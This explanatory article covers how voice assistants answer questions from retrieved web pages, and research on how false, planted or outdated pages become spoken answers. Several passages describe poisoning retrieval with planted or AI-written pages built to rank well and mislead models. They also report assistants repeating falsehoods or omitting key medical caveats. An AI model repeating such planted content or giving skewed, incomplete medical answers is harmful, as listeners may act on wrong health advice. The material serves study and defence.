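# Source errors, misinformation and over-reliance in voice assistants that answer from retrieved pages

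## How does a voice assistant look something up and speak the answer?

A voice assistant answers spoken questions aloud, on a smart speaker or phone, in a car or through an app. Well-known examples are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google's Gemini Live and OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice. For most of the 2010s, people used assistants mainly for timers, music and the weather. Since 2023, all four companies have released versions that run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and generate new text piece by piece.

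A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which ends at some date. Many assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes the answer from them. RAG keeps answers current, but it also makes each answer depend on the pages the search returned, which the listener often never sees.

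The companies publish only rough usage figures. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, but that total includes dictation, where a person speaks and ChatGPT may reply in writing. Amazon reports that customers have bought over 600 million Alexa devices, which includes devices no longer in use.

### One question, from microphone to loudspeaker

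Suppose someone with a nosebleed asks a phone how to stop it. Standard first aid is to sit up, lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose for ten to fifteen minutes. Older folk advice is to tip the head back, which sends the blood down the throat.

Speech recognition software first turns the spoken question into text, such as "how do I stop a nosebleed". If it gets a word wrong, the error can affect both the search and the spoken answer.

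The assistant then needs a search query, which often differs from what the person said. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. After reviewing the first results, it may send more specific queries. It can also add details the user did not mention this time, such as an approximate location or a fact from an earlier conversation. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for vegan ones in that city. Similarly, if someone who once mentioned taking a blood thinner asks about nosebleeds, ChatGPT might search for nosebleeds on blood thinners.

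In retrieval, the system matches that query against an index, a stored record of the pages a search company has collected with a program called a crawler. The index does not hold the whole web. A site becomes eligible for ChatGPT's results by allowing OpenAI's crawler, so if a hospital blocks the crawler and a wellness blog allows it, ChatGPT may use the blog instead.

Next the system ranks the pages it found. OpenAI says its ranking uses "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information" but does not list them. The order matters because a language model usually works from a handful of pages, so the model may never receive a page far down the list.

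The system now gives the language model the question and text from the chosen pages, and the model writes an answer. It may take the posture from one page, the number of minutes from another and the advice on when to see a doctor from a third, and combine them into a few smooth sentences that no single author wrote. In the last stage, speech output, a synthetic voice reads the answer aloud.

### Separate components and single speech models

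ChatGPT's first voice mode ran as a chain of three separate models. One transcribed the speech, a language model wrote the reply and a third read it out. Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI engineers, point out in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that running the models in series added delay and ignored cues such as tone and pacing. But because a chain produces the answer as text before the voice reads it, developers have an obvious place to check its accuracy.

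A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without separate stages for transcribing speech and reading the answer aloud. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes one neural network that handles text, images and sound, and replies to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, close to the gap between speakers in human conversation. The voice mode that OpenAI built this way still worked in turns. It waited for silence before answering, so it sometimes interrupted a person who had only paused.

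GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, partly separates the work again. Its voice model can listen and speak at the same time, but it sends questions that need a web search to a larger model, GPT‑5.5 at launch, and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Live finds hard-to-locate information on the web better than the earlier voice mode did. In the nosebleed example, the user might hear a few filler words while GPT‑5.5 searches, reads and drafts an answer, which the voice model then speaks.

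The whole process has to be fast. Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model can fill a short wait but can't hide a long one, so the engineers counted the whole lookup as part of the time a listener would tolerate. They start a session with the larger model before the user has asked for anything, and they adjusted its reasoning effort, output limits and calls to outside tools to get results sooner. Amazon describes the same tension between accuracy and speed in Alexa+, the language-model version of Alexa that it announced in February 2025. To manage this, Amazon uses a router that picks a model for each request from a pool that includes its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude.

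Google also cut its delay with Gemini 4 Live, released on December 2, 2026. It begins to speak after 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the time its predecessor took, according to company figures reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times* (McNeal, 2026). That is only the time to the first sound, and finding and comparing pages can take much longer. An assistant that spent half a minute comparing ten pages on nosebleeds might be more accurate, but it would be too slow for conversation.

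### From one snippet to a composed answer

Older assistants did not compose answers to factual questions. Google Assistant typically found a short passage on a high-ranking page, the same "featured snippet" that appeared at the top of Google's search results, and read it out after the name of the site. Siri often responded to general-knowledge questions by showing a page of Google results, until an update in late 2024, described by Cult of Mac, let it offer to pass them to ChatGPT instead. Many owners stopped asking such questions. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recalls using the old Siri for little besides reminders, timers, music and messages.

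A snippet can be wrong, but its wording comes from one source, and a listener who hears the site's name knows which site is responsible. When a language model writes the answer, it generates new wording and may combine several pages, so the listener can trace a sentence to its source only if the system records the source and passes it on.

Siri was the last of the four to change. On June 8, 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, an assistant that answers questions from the web "on virtually any topic" (Apple, 2026). Apple released it to the public with iOS 27 on September 14, after a delay that *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026) puts at two years. Siri AI runs on Apple's own models, partly on the device and partly on servers, and Apple used Google's Gemini models in training them, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). MacRumors' *LLM Siri With 'World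 Knowledge' Search Feature Coming in Early 2026* (2025), citing a Bloomberg report, said some Apple executives had begun calling the search feature an "answer engine".

Two people who say "Hey Siri" to similar phones can reach quite different systems, because the old Siri is still in use. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, Siri AI is a beta that owners have to choose, and they can go back to "Siri Classic". Siri AI also needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and Apple's launch plans excluded China, as well as iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

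### When each assistant searches the web

OpenAI says ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and that users can also ask it to search during a voice conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, the current mode, Live, can use web search, and it becomes the only mode when the two older ones retire on December 11, 2026. First aid for a nosebleed does not change from week to week, so ChatGPT might well answer the nosebleed question from training alone, without retrieving a page, and that answer can sound exactly like one based on a search.

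Apple's examples of questions for Siri AI concern the next solar eclipse and a musician's tour dates, where current information matters. Apple does not explain in its announcement when Siri AI searches and when it answers from the model alone.

Amazon says Alexa+ uses "grounding techniques", which tie a model's answer to outside information, and partnerships with the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post and more than 200 other outlets. The company's help page *What Is Briefing with Alexa+?* confirms that the spoken news briefings draw on articles Amazon licenses from such partners. A list of chosen publishers keeps out many bad pages, but it helps less with questions such as how to treat a nosebleed, which news outlets seldom cover. Amazon's launch post does not make clear when Alexa+ searches the open web for answers to such questions.

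Google offers two voice products that are easy to confuse. Search Live is a voice interface to Google Search and speaks an answer that an AI model writes from the web. Gemini Live is the conversational mode of the Gemini app. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* lists the services that Gemini Live can use, including Calendar, Flights and YouTube, and says it can automatically use public information from Google Maps. The list does not include web search. Gemini models can search, since Google sells developers a tool that connects them to live web content, but the list doesn't show when Gemini Live does so. The new Gemini 4 Live model runs in both products.

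### What a listener does not have

Someone who types the nosebleed question into a search engine gets a list in which four results, from hospitals and a first-aid charity, give the same advice and a fifth, from a blog, differs. The reader can see the disagreement before opening any of the pages. Someone who asks a voice assistant hears only the one answer the assistant has selected.

The reader also sees links. A web address and a date take a second to read, and they help the reader tell a health service from a shop that sells nasal spray, or this year's guidance from a fifteen-year-old article. Attribution means telling the user which source an answer comes from. On a page it can be a small link at the end of a sentence, but a voice assistant has to say it aloud, which takes up the listener's time.

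Listeners also can't reread a spoken answer as they could a written one. The assistant sets the pace, and someone who misses whether it said ten minutes or two must ask again and may get a differently worded reply.

Screens restore some of this. ChatGPT's Live mode shows its words as text while it speaks, although OpenAI cautions that the saved transcript may not match exactly what either side said. Gemini Live has captions that the user must switch on, and it provides a transcript after the chat ends. Sources are shown less consistently. Search Live puts links on the screen while it talks, which is useful, as Search Engine Land noted, "if you are watching the screen". Apple's assistant cites sources, according to Beebom's *Siri AI*, a preview on a gadget site. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* states that some Gemini answers come with no links or sources. Search Engine Journal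 observed that OpenAI's launch post for GPT‑Live did not specify whether a spoken answer names its sources, shows them or omits them.

All of these aids work only if the person is looking at a screen. But Apple promotes Siri AI for CarPlay and AirPods, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT in CarPlay while telling drivers not to handle the phone in a moving car. OpenAI also advises people to open a cited source, check that it supports the answer and look at its date. These checks require a screen and a free hand, so they are difficult for the person in the example, who is using one hand to pinch a nose.

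### Where a false statement comes from

A wrong answer can have two different origins. One is a propagated source error, a false or misleading statement in an answer that comes from a retrieved document. For example, the search might return an old page that advises tipping the head back, and the assistant repeats that advice to the user. The model may have reproduced the page faithfully, in which case the fault lies in the page and in the system that picked it.

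Suppose every retrieved page gives the correct advice, to pinch the nose for ten minutes or more, but the assistant says thirty seconds is enough. This is a hallucination, a false statement the model produces without support from any retrieved document. The term also covers false answers a model gives from training alone, without searching.

Companies present retrieval largely as a cure for hallucination. Amazon acknowledges that language models sometimes hallucinate and offers grounding as its response, and Google lists fewer hallucinations among the benefits of connecting a model to Search. But grounding makes the model rely more on the retrieved documents, which helps when they are right but also lets their errors into the answer. A developer can look for hallucinations by comparing the answer with the retrieved pages, but that comparison won't reveal an error copied from those pages.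 Catching one requires some judgement about the pages themselves.

### Trust and reliance

Whether a false answer causes harm depends on what the listener does with it. Everyday language conflates trust and reliance. Trust is a user's belief that the assistant or its answer is dependable, which researchers usually measure by asking people for ratings. Reliance is accepting an answer or acting on it, which they measure by observing behaviour.

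How much people trust a voice assistant may not match how much they rely on it. A father may rate his assistant highly and still check a health service's page before treating his child. Someone else may rate it poorly but follow its instructions because a person is bleeding and there is no time to look further, and ratings alone would not reveal that danger.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer. A person who follows an assistant's advice without checking it has over-relied only if the advice is wrong, as with the advice to tip the head back. An experimenter who wants to measure over-reliance therefore has to include wrong answers on purpose.

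Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's accuracy. A listener who believes everything an assistant says trusts it too much, while one who ignores sound first aid advice because the assistant once got a film time wrong trusts it too little. Accuracy also varies by subject, so the same assistant may be excellent at converting ounces to grams and much less reliable on medicines. A listener with calibrated trust would accept the conversion and check the answer about medicine, but needs some sign of which answers to check.

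## How does a false page become a false answer?

A false page can mislead a listener only if the search system selects it and the language model uses it. The assistant could stop the error at either stage, but both stages often fail because they depend on how well a page fits the question, and a false page can fit very well.

### Where bad pages come from

A false statement can reach the web without anyone meaning to deceive. Someone writing a first aid page from memory may repeat a parent's advice to tip the head back during a nosebleed, and other sites may copy the page. Commercial pages are more often slanted than plainly wrong. A shop's article on nosebleeds may describe the right posture but present a nasal spray as necessary.

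Some pages were correct when they were written but are now out of date. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) uses the example of Bernardo Silva, a footballer who moved from Manchester City to Real Madrid, though older pages still list him at Manchester City. *ConflictScore* (2026) uses the example of a search for the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, which can return different figures from different years.

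Jokes and satire can also become false answers. In May 2024, Google's AI-written search answers advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) traces the advice to a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. The model had reproduced both pages faithfully, so these were propagated source errors, not hallucinations. Someone who heard the answers read aloud would have had no sign that the advice began as a joke.

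Language models have also made it cheap to fill a website with plausible articles that nobody has checked, often to earn advertising money. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written false pages about health and found that some kinds misled models far more than human-written false pages did. Researchers had generated the AI-written pages for experiments, so the result doesn't show how common such pages are.

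Some people plant falsehoods, hoping that search systems will collect them and AI systems will repeat them. Russian-linked sites are the best-known suspects, but researchers dispute how much of their apparent success comes from data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages.

Assistants draw on a wide mix of sites. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) classified 761,495 citations from text-based models that search the web. Blogs and social media accounted for 29.2% of them, private companies for 21.1%, official institutions for 17.5% and research papers for 8.8%. The first two groups, which received about half the citations, often publish text that no editor or specialist has checked. These shares don't measure error, because a blogger may be a nurse and a company is usually right about its own opening hours.

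### Voice apps from outside developers

A voice assistant can also pass on text from an outside developer's app. Amazon calls these apps Skills, and Google called its version Actions. For *Misinformation in Third-party Voice Applications* (2023), Bispham, Sattar and colleagues built a chatbot to converse with 590 Actions and 1,022 Skills that offered "facts", then read the transcripts. They found misinformation in 17 of the 1,612 apps, about 1%. Some Skills never started, so the share among working apps was a little higher.

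Most of the cases look like honest mistakes. Two Skills said that the world had eradicated chickenpox, presumably a confusion with smallpox. Four Actions put the average Indian meal at 100 calories, in almost the same words, which suggests that the developers copied one another or a common source. The researchers suspected intent in one case, an Action that told users that children in Pakistan have no legal right to a free education. They also counted opinions presented as fact, such as "Christianity is based on fear", so a stricter definition would give a lower total.

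Alexa opened seven of the eight Skills with misinformation in place of the ones the researchers had asked for. Listeners in that position have not chosen the source, and may not know that it is an outside developer's app. Bispham and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users did not always realise this. Listeners may therefore attribute the developer's error to Amazon or Google. Vetting an app before release doesn't prevent such errors, because the developer keeps the text on their own server and can change it afterwards.

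### Why ranking by relevance lets them through

To find relevant pages, many retrieval systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare the question's list, *q*, with a passage's list, *d*, is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

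The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom line divides by the size of each list, so only their direction counts. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the question about stopping a nosebleed becomes (3, 4), a hospital page that says to lean forward becomes (4, 3), and a blog that says to lean back becomes (5, 12). The hospital page scores 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, and the blog scores 63 ÷ 65, or 0.97. The blog ranks higher because its wording is slightly closer to the question's, and the calculation does not measure whether the advice works.

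*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) used this score to pick one paragraph from each page in its web search results. For 86.83% of the candidate questions, the search returned at least one page that answered yes and at least one that answered no. Pages on both sides are relevant to the question, so relevance can't show which side is right.

*MOLDCAST* (2026) provides a sharper test, using pairs of nearly identical Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit. One sentence in each pair supports a claim and the other refutes it, and in most pairs the difference is a changed number or name. The researchers reworded one sentence and used it as a search query. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for only 1.2% of queries. The queries were statements rather than questions, but people often build a mistake into a question. Someone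 who asks "how far back should I tip my head for a nosebleed?" is likely to get pages that share the mistake ahead of pages that correct it.

Commercial search engines combine relevance with other signals, and OpenAI says its ranking also aims for reliable pages. Systems that rank by relevance alone can select mostly false pages. Amirshahi and colleagues mixed genuine health pages with false ones written by AI, and had MonoT5, a standard program for reordering search results by relevance, choose ten passages for each question. The AI-written pages, which their creators had designed to rank well, made up roughly 78% of all the documents but filled 92% to 94% of the places. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered neutrally worded questions from those passages, it reached the medically correct verdict on 24.9% of questions about COVID-19 and 13.0% of questions about other health topics.

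A retriever's training may also bias it. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a retriever still finds a document that conflicts with what it learned in training. The benchmark uses about 63,000 pairs of texts, each with an original and a version edited to contradict known facts.

### When the page and the model disagree

Even if a false page is retrieved, the model could still answer correctly from its own knowledge. A large model's training data contains the standard advice on nosebleeds many times. If the retrieved page instead advises tipping the head back, the result is a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between what the model learned in training and a retrieved document, or between two retrieved documents.

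Developers usually want a model to favor a retrieved page over its training data because the page may be newer or more detailed, so the instructions often tell it to answer from the documents. This can lead the model to drop a correct answer because of one bad page, since corrections and errors both reach it as fluent passages that contradict what it learned. For example, the page is right if it places Silva at Real Madrid when the training data place him at Manchester City, but wrong if it recommends leaning back when the training data recommend leaning forward.

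Pham Van and Tran tested whether the size of the disagreement helps tell these cases apart. They compared the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, assigned to possible next words with and without a document. When the document was false, the average disagreement was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). The measure can therefore be used to detect a conflict, but not to decide whether to believe the model or the document.

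In early experiments from 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models tended to keep their original answers, as summarised in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026). Later researchers traced this to the crudeness of the swaps. Models readily followed a false passage when it was coherent and convincing.

Telling a model to be sceptical does not stop misleading pages from causing wrong answers. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on questions paired with altered passages. The model answered 91.5% of the questions correctly with no passage and 42.0% with a misleading one, although it had been instructed to put the correct answer first and to treat possibly misleading text with scepticism.

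A false document can stop a model from answering correctly without making it repeat the false answer. Pham Van and Tran looked at 267 cases in which Llama would have been right without the document. Given a false set of facts, it was wrong in about 20% of the cases, right in about 12%, and gave no answer in the remaining two-thirds. The correct knowledge could still be used. When the researchers had a larger Qwen model write down its own knowledge before answering, it was right in 67.0% of such cases, compared with 8.2% when it just read the facts and answered.

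### The misleading rate

To measure the damage from a bad page, researchers have to exclude questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. The misleading rate does this:

$$\text{misleading rate}=\frac{\text{answers right without retrieval but wrong with a misleading document}}{\text{answers right without retrieval}}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without retrieval and gets 800 right. Researchers then add a misleading page to every question, and 400 of those 800 answers become wrong. The misleading rate is 400 ÷ 800, or 50%. The other 200 questions are excluded because the model had already answered them incorrectly without the page.

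Comparing only drops in accuracy can make a weaker model look more robust than a stronger one, even when both have the same misleading rate. If those 200 answers stay wrong, the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. A weaker model that starts with 200 right answers and loses 100 also has a misleading rate of 50%, but its accuracy falls by only 20 points.

### What happens when the instructions put documents first

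*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured misleading rates for fifteen systems. Its rate counts only answers that repeat the specific falsehood the researchers planted, not refusals or other mistakes. The systems answered in writing, and most of the questions were trivia from three standard collections.

For each question, the researchers took a passage that supported the correct answer and edited one statement so that it supported a wrong answer of the same type. In one passage, they changed "Tomb Raider" to "Uncharted". They then gave each system one of two instructions. One told the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken. The other allowed it to rely on its own knowledge instead when the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

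The instruction that put documents first produced higher misleading rates for every system. The average gap across all fifteen systems was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the question collection. The table shows average misleading rates on TriviaQA, one of the trivia collections, and on English-language medical exam questions.

| Systems tested | Trivia, documents first | Trivia, own knowledge allowed | Medical, documents first | Medical, own knowledge allowed |
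|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven large models used online, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% | 24.0% | 11.1% |
| Four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Four research systems trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% | 49.9% | 40.1% |

Even when allowed to disagree, the large models repeated the planted falsehood on about one in ten questions that they had answered correctly on their own. The systems trained to search had the highest rates under both instructions. Their training may have made them rely on what they find, but they differ from the other systems in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

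On average, systems followed the false statement most often when it came at the end of the passage and least often when it came in the middle. A separate check on 300 questions confirmed only that, under the documents-first instruction, the end was more influential than the middle.

The comparison between groups is rough because each system's rate covers only the questions it first answered correctly. For the English medical questions, that was 912 out of 1,000 for GPT-5.6 and 583 for Llama-3-8B. The edits were also imperfect. Human reviewers fully approved 88.1% of a sample of 1,000. When the researchers kept only the approved edits, the gap between the two instructions grew slightly, so poor editing does not explain the gap.

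A developer chooses this instruction, and the person talking to the assistant does not normally hear it. Two assistants could use the same model and search engine and still differ in how often they repeat errors from bad pages.

### When only some of the pages are false

A real search usually returns a mixture of true and false pages. Yigit-Sert (2026) tested such mixtures in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, using 100 written questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Without retrieval, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. The models then received three passages per question and were told to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones in an encyclopedic tone.

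GPT-4o lost 37.8% of its correct answers with no false passages, 41.9% with one, 45.9% with two and 56.8% with three. Llama lost between 41.7% and 58.3% across the same four conditions. The false text therefore explains only part of the loss, about 19 percentage points for GPT-4o with three false passages.

How firmly the models expressed their wrong answers helps explain the other results. Yigit-Sert scored each answer from 0 for hesitant to 2 for assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average with false passages than with true ones. Because the scale only goes up to 2, its wrong answers with true passages must have been mostly hesitant. Yigit-Sert selected the Wikipedia passages automatically, and some may not have contained the answer, so the model probably hedged instead of stating something false.

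False passages caused a different kind of error. One model first gave the correct answer that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but changed it to 97 billion after reading the false text. The new answer expressed no doubt, so a listener would have no hesitation to notice if it were spoken aloud.

These results come from one small set of questions, two old models, and one person's judgements of which answers were right. The broad pattern matches what Zhou and colleagues found, but the exact percentages are weak evidence.

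### Health questions

Amirshahi and colleagues used both real web pages and artificial ones. Their 49 questions came from a research competition on health misinformation, where expert assessors had already labelled web pages as helpful or harmful. The researchers gave six models one page at a time and checked whether the written answer agreed with medical evidence. They counted every question, including those the model got wrong without a page, so their figures measure accuracy rather than how often pages misled the model.

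On general health topics, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 88.9% of the time with no page, 98.2% with a helpful page and 37.7% with a harmful one. With a false page that a language model had written from scratch, it was correct only 4.4% of the time. GPT-5 was correct 43.4% of the time with a harmful page and 2.6% with an AI-written one.

Falsehoods about COVID-19 misled the models less often. Given a harmful page, GPT-4.1 still answered 70.3% of those questions correctly. The researchers suggest that developers trained models harder against misinformation about the pandemic than against claims about duct tape for warts or toothpaste for pimples. If so, a model's performance on a well-known falsehood is a poor guide to how it will handle an obscure one, and household remedies are the kind of thing people ask voice assistants about.

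The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Some versions presupposed the wrong answer, for example by stating that a doctor had recommended a treatment that does not work. With no page, such wording cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health from 88.9% to 66.7%. Adding a harmful page lowered it further, to 32.6%.

Helpful pages partly offset the effect of false ones. When GPT-4.1 received an AI-written false page and a helpful one, its accuracy on questions that leaned towards the truth rose from 1.7% to between 39% and 45%, depending on their order. When eight of ten passages were helpful, it was correct almost every time. A system that retrieves several independent pages is therefore safer than one that relies on a single page, provided most of them are sound.

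The samples are small. The score of 88.9% comes from 27 questions, and its margin of error runs from 74% to 100%. An AI model, not a doctor, judged the verdicts. But the drop to 37.7% is far too large for these weaknesses to explain.

### Does it matter how the text reaches the model?

Search results often reach a model as a tool result, a marked message containing an outside program's output. If models gave these messages extra weight, a false claim might become more persuasive just because a search returned it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, looked for this effect in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

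In an artificial task, the model had to report the colour code of a made-up item, or abstain if it lacked grounds for an answer. It repeated a wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, but in none of 22 usable trials when the code appeared in an earlier remark by the assistant itself. A repeat four days later found a smaller difference, with 7 of 24 trials against 0 of 24.

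Bronder then ran a fairer comparison, in which the user told the model in advance to expect two records and asked it to inspect both. One came as a tool result, and the other followed immediately as ordinary text. The model adopted the wrong code from the tool result in 57 of 60 trials and from the plain text in all 60, so it followed false records even without the tool-result format. The earlier gap may have arisen because the model had been asked to consult a record, and its own past remark was not one.

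A warning label did not help. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials when the tool result included a note that nobody had checked the claim. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that could check the code against a reliable source. The model used it every time and adopted no false codes in 96 trials. Few real questions can be checked so easily against a perfect source, so this result is closer to a best case than to a forecast of how the model would perform in ordinary use.

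Bronder had invented the codes, so Claude had no knowledge that contradicted them and the task did not test knowledge conflict. Following the record was reasonable. An assistant is in a similar position when someone asks about an obscure local event that its training data didn't cover.

How authoritative a source seems can matter more than the format of the message. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave misleading documents to Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that writes long reports from many sources. The tool adopted the false conclusion in 54% of cases when the documents seemed to come from high-authority sources, but in only 8% when they seemed to come from low-authority ones. Repetition also raised the rate, from 27% with one document to 54% with three. A tool that discounts poor sources in this way has some defence against a careless blog, but less against a falsehood that is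 written like a research paper or copied by several sites.

### What planted documents can't measure

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the false text. Zhou and colleagues switched off live search, and Amirshahi and colleagues used a fixed collection of documents. Such tests show what a model does when given a false page, but not how often real searches return one.

How often searches return a misleading page matters as much as the misleading rate. Suppose a model could answer 1,000 questions correctly alone and has a misleading rate of 22%, roughly the average for the large models under the documents-first instruction. About seven answers go wrong if searches return a misleading page for 30 of the questions, and 66 go wrong if they return one for 300.

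Studies of real searches give partial answers, all from text-based systems. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) sent 100 questions to three search services that developers connect to AI systems. Each service returned roughly 1,700 to 2,100 snippets, most of which neither gave nor contradicted the correct answer. Brave returned 63 snippets that contradicted it and 79 that gave it, compared with 54 and 28 for Tavily and 65 and 26 for Firecrawl. Contradicting snippets were only about 3% of the total, but they outnumbered the correct ones from Tavily and Firecrawl. With so few questions, the exact ratios are uncertain.

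Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, used 100 claims that fact-checkers had investigated to test four chat assistants with web search on. Of the rated sources that the assistants cited, 0.7% to 2.3% had low credibility, but 3.5% to 15% of the conversations included at least one source of disinformation. The second range is higher partly because each answer cited many sources, about 20 on average for GPT-5. An assistant may also cite a bad source in order to reject its claim, so these figures measure exposure to bad sources. Everyday questions would probably produce lower figures, because the test covered subjects full of misinformation.

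### The case for following documents

Developers can reasonably reply that a model must sometimes let a page overrule its training. Otherwise it would still place Bernardo Silva at Manchester City, and it could not give tomorrow's weather or last night's score. *Retrieved but Not Read* examines the opposite failure, in which a model has search results but does not use them.

Good pages also correct many errors. In the health experiments, a helpful page raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on general topics from 70.4% to 97.4%. Zhou and colleagues separately tested two small models on the questions each had first got wrong. When given an unedited passage that contained the correct answer, the models answered correctly about 70% to 73% of the time.

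In that check, when the models were told to put documents first instead of being allowed to use their own knowledge, the share of correct answers they abandoned rose by 14.0 percentage points for one model and 9.7 for the other. They did not correct measurably more mistakes. For at least these two models, allowing disagreement with a page did little harm, because they already followed correct pages without the stricter instruction.

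Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule can be right everywhere. They score a system +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and multiply the average by 100. If a share *p* of the documents is right, the score of a fixed rule is

$$S(p)=p\,S_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms on the right are its scores with right and with wrong documents. In their tests on facts from Wikidata, a public database, methods that followed the documents scored around +70 with right documents and −65 with wrong ones. The same model answering from memory was right about as often as it was wrong, for a score near −1 whatever the documents contained. Putting these numbers into the formula, following documents beats memory once more than about 47% of them are right.

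Most searches probably meet that threshold easily, which supports the developers' position. But the threshold rises with how much the model already knows. The Wikidata questions were hard for the model, so even mediocre documents were worth following. A large model has a good memory of first aid for a nosebleed, so the pages would have to be right far more often for following them blindly to be worthwhile.

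Comparisons of systems with and without search, again for text, have mixed results. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared live web search with a current copy of Wikipedia, a copy from 2018 and a noisy collection of web pages. Live search gave the most accurate answers, but it made models worse at recognising questions that have no answer. *WildSEEK* (2026) found that turning on search did not meaningfully improve the factual accuracy of GPT, Gemini and Claude models.

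Search may help by letting a system answer more questions. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, compared nine systems on questions from real search logs. When the systems gave a definite answer, they were right between 73.2% and 78.9% of the time, whether they searched or not. But search engines gave a definite answer to more than 83% of the questions, while the language model Qwen-Max, on its own, did so for fewer than half. At 75% accuracy, a system that answers 83 of 100 questions gives about 62 right answers and 21 wrong ones, while one that answers 45 gives about 34 right and 11 wrong.

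## How can accurate pages still produce a misleading spoken answer?

A hospital's page on nosebleeds might say to lean forward and pinch the nose, then add that anyone taking a blood thinner should seek medical help sooner. If an assistant speaks only the first part, a listener who takes a blood thinner misses the advice that matters most to them. Checking the answer against the page for false statements would not catch the omission, because everything the assistant said is correct.

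*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that medical answers from RAG systems often mislead even when the source pages are accurate. A doctor asked about the risks of an operation considers why the patient is asking, and will probably mention how rare the risks are and what the operation achieves. RAG systems tend to take the question literally and treat each page as a store of separate facts. They can repeat a sentence without the conditions around it, leave out sources the patient would have wanted, and accept a mistaken assumption in the question.

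To test this, the researchers sent 178 health queries to two systems that answer in text, Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written answers above its search results) and the AI search engine Perplexity. Some queries concerned 13 conditions that doctors dispute, such as adrenal fatigue and wind turbine syndrome. When the query was only the condition's name, every answer mentioned the dispute. When the query was for the condition's symptoms, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did. Someone who searches for symptoms probably already believes in the condition, so they need the warning more.

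Other queries asked about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave figures for how often complications occur. Google mentioned benefits in 6% of its answers and Perplexity in 10%, even though some of the sources emphasized benefits over risks. A list of complications that omits how likely they are could frighten a patient away from a useful operation.

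### One article, two opposite answers

Wong and colleagues asked one of the systems why a double mastectomy (surgery to remove both breasts, usually to treat or prevent cancer) is dangerous. On the same day, they asked it why the operation is safe. Both answers cited the same Medical News Today article, "What to know about double mastectomy".

The first answer was that the operation is dangerous because it is major surgery, with a greater risk of infection, bleeding, blood clots and nerve damage than removing one breast. The second was that it is safe for people at very high risk of breast cancer, particularly those with BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene mutations, because it greatly reduces their chance of developing the disease. Each answer is defensible, but a patient who heard only one would get the half of a balanced article that matched how she had phrased her question.

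A third query asked whether to have the operation. The answer said that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from coming back. The cited page said that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific mutations. The answer omitted this, so a patient without such a mutation might choose the larger operation expecting extra protection that it would not give her.

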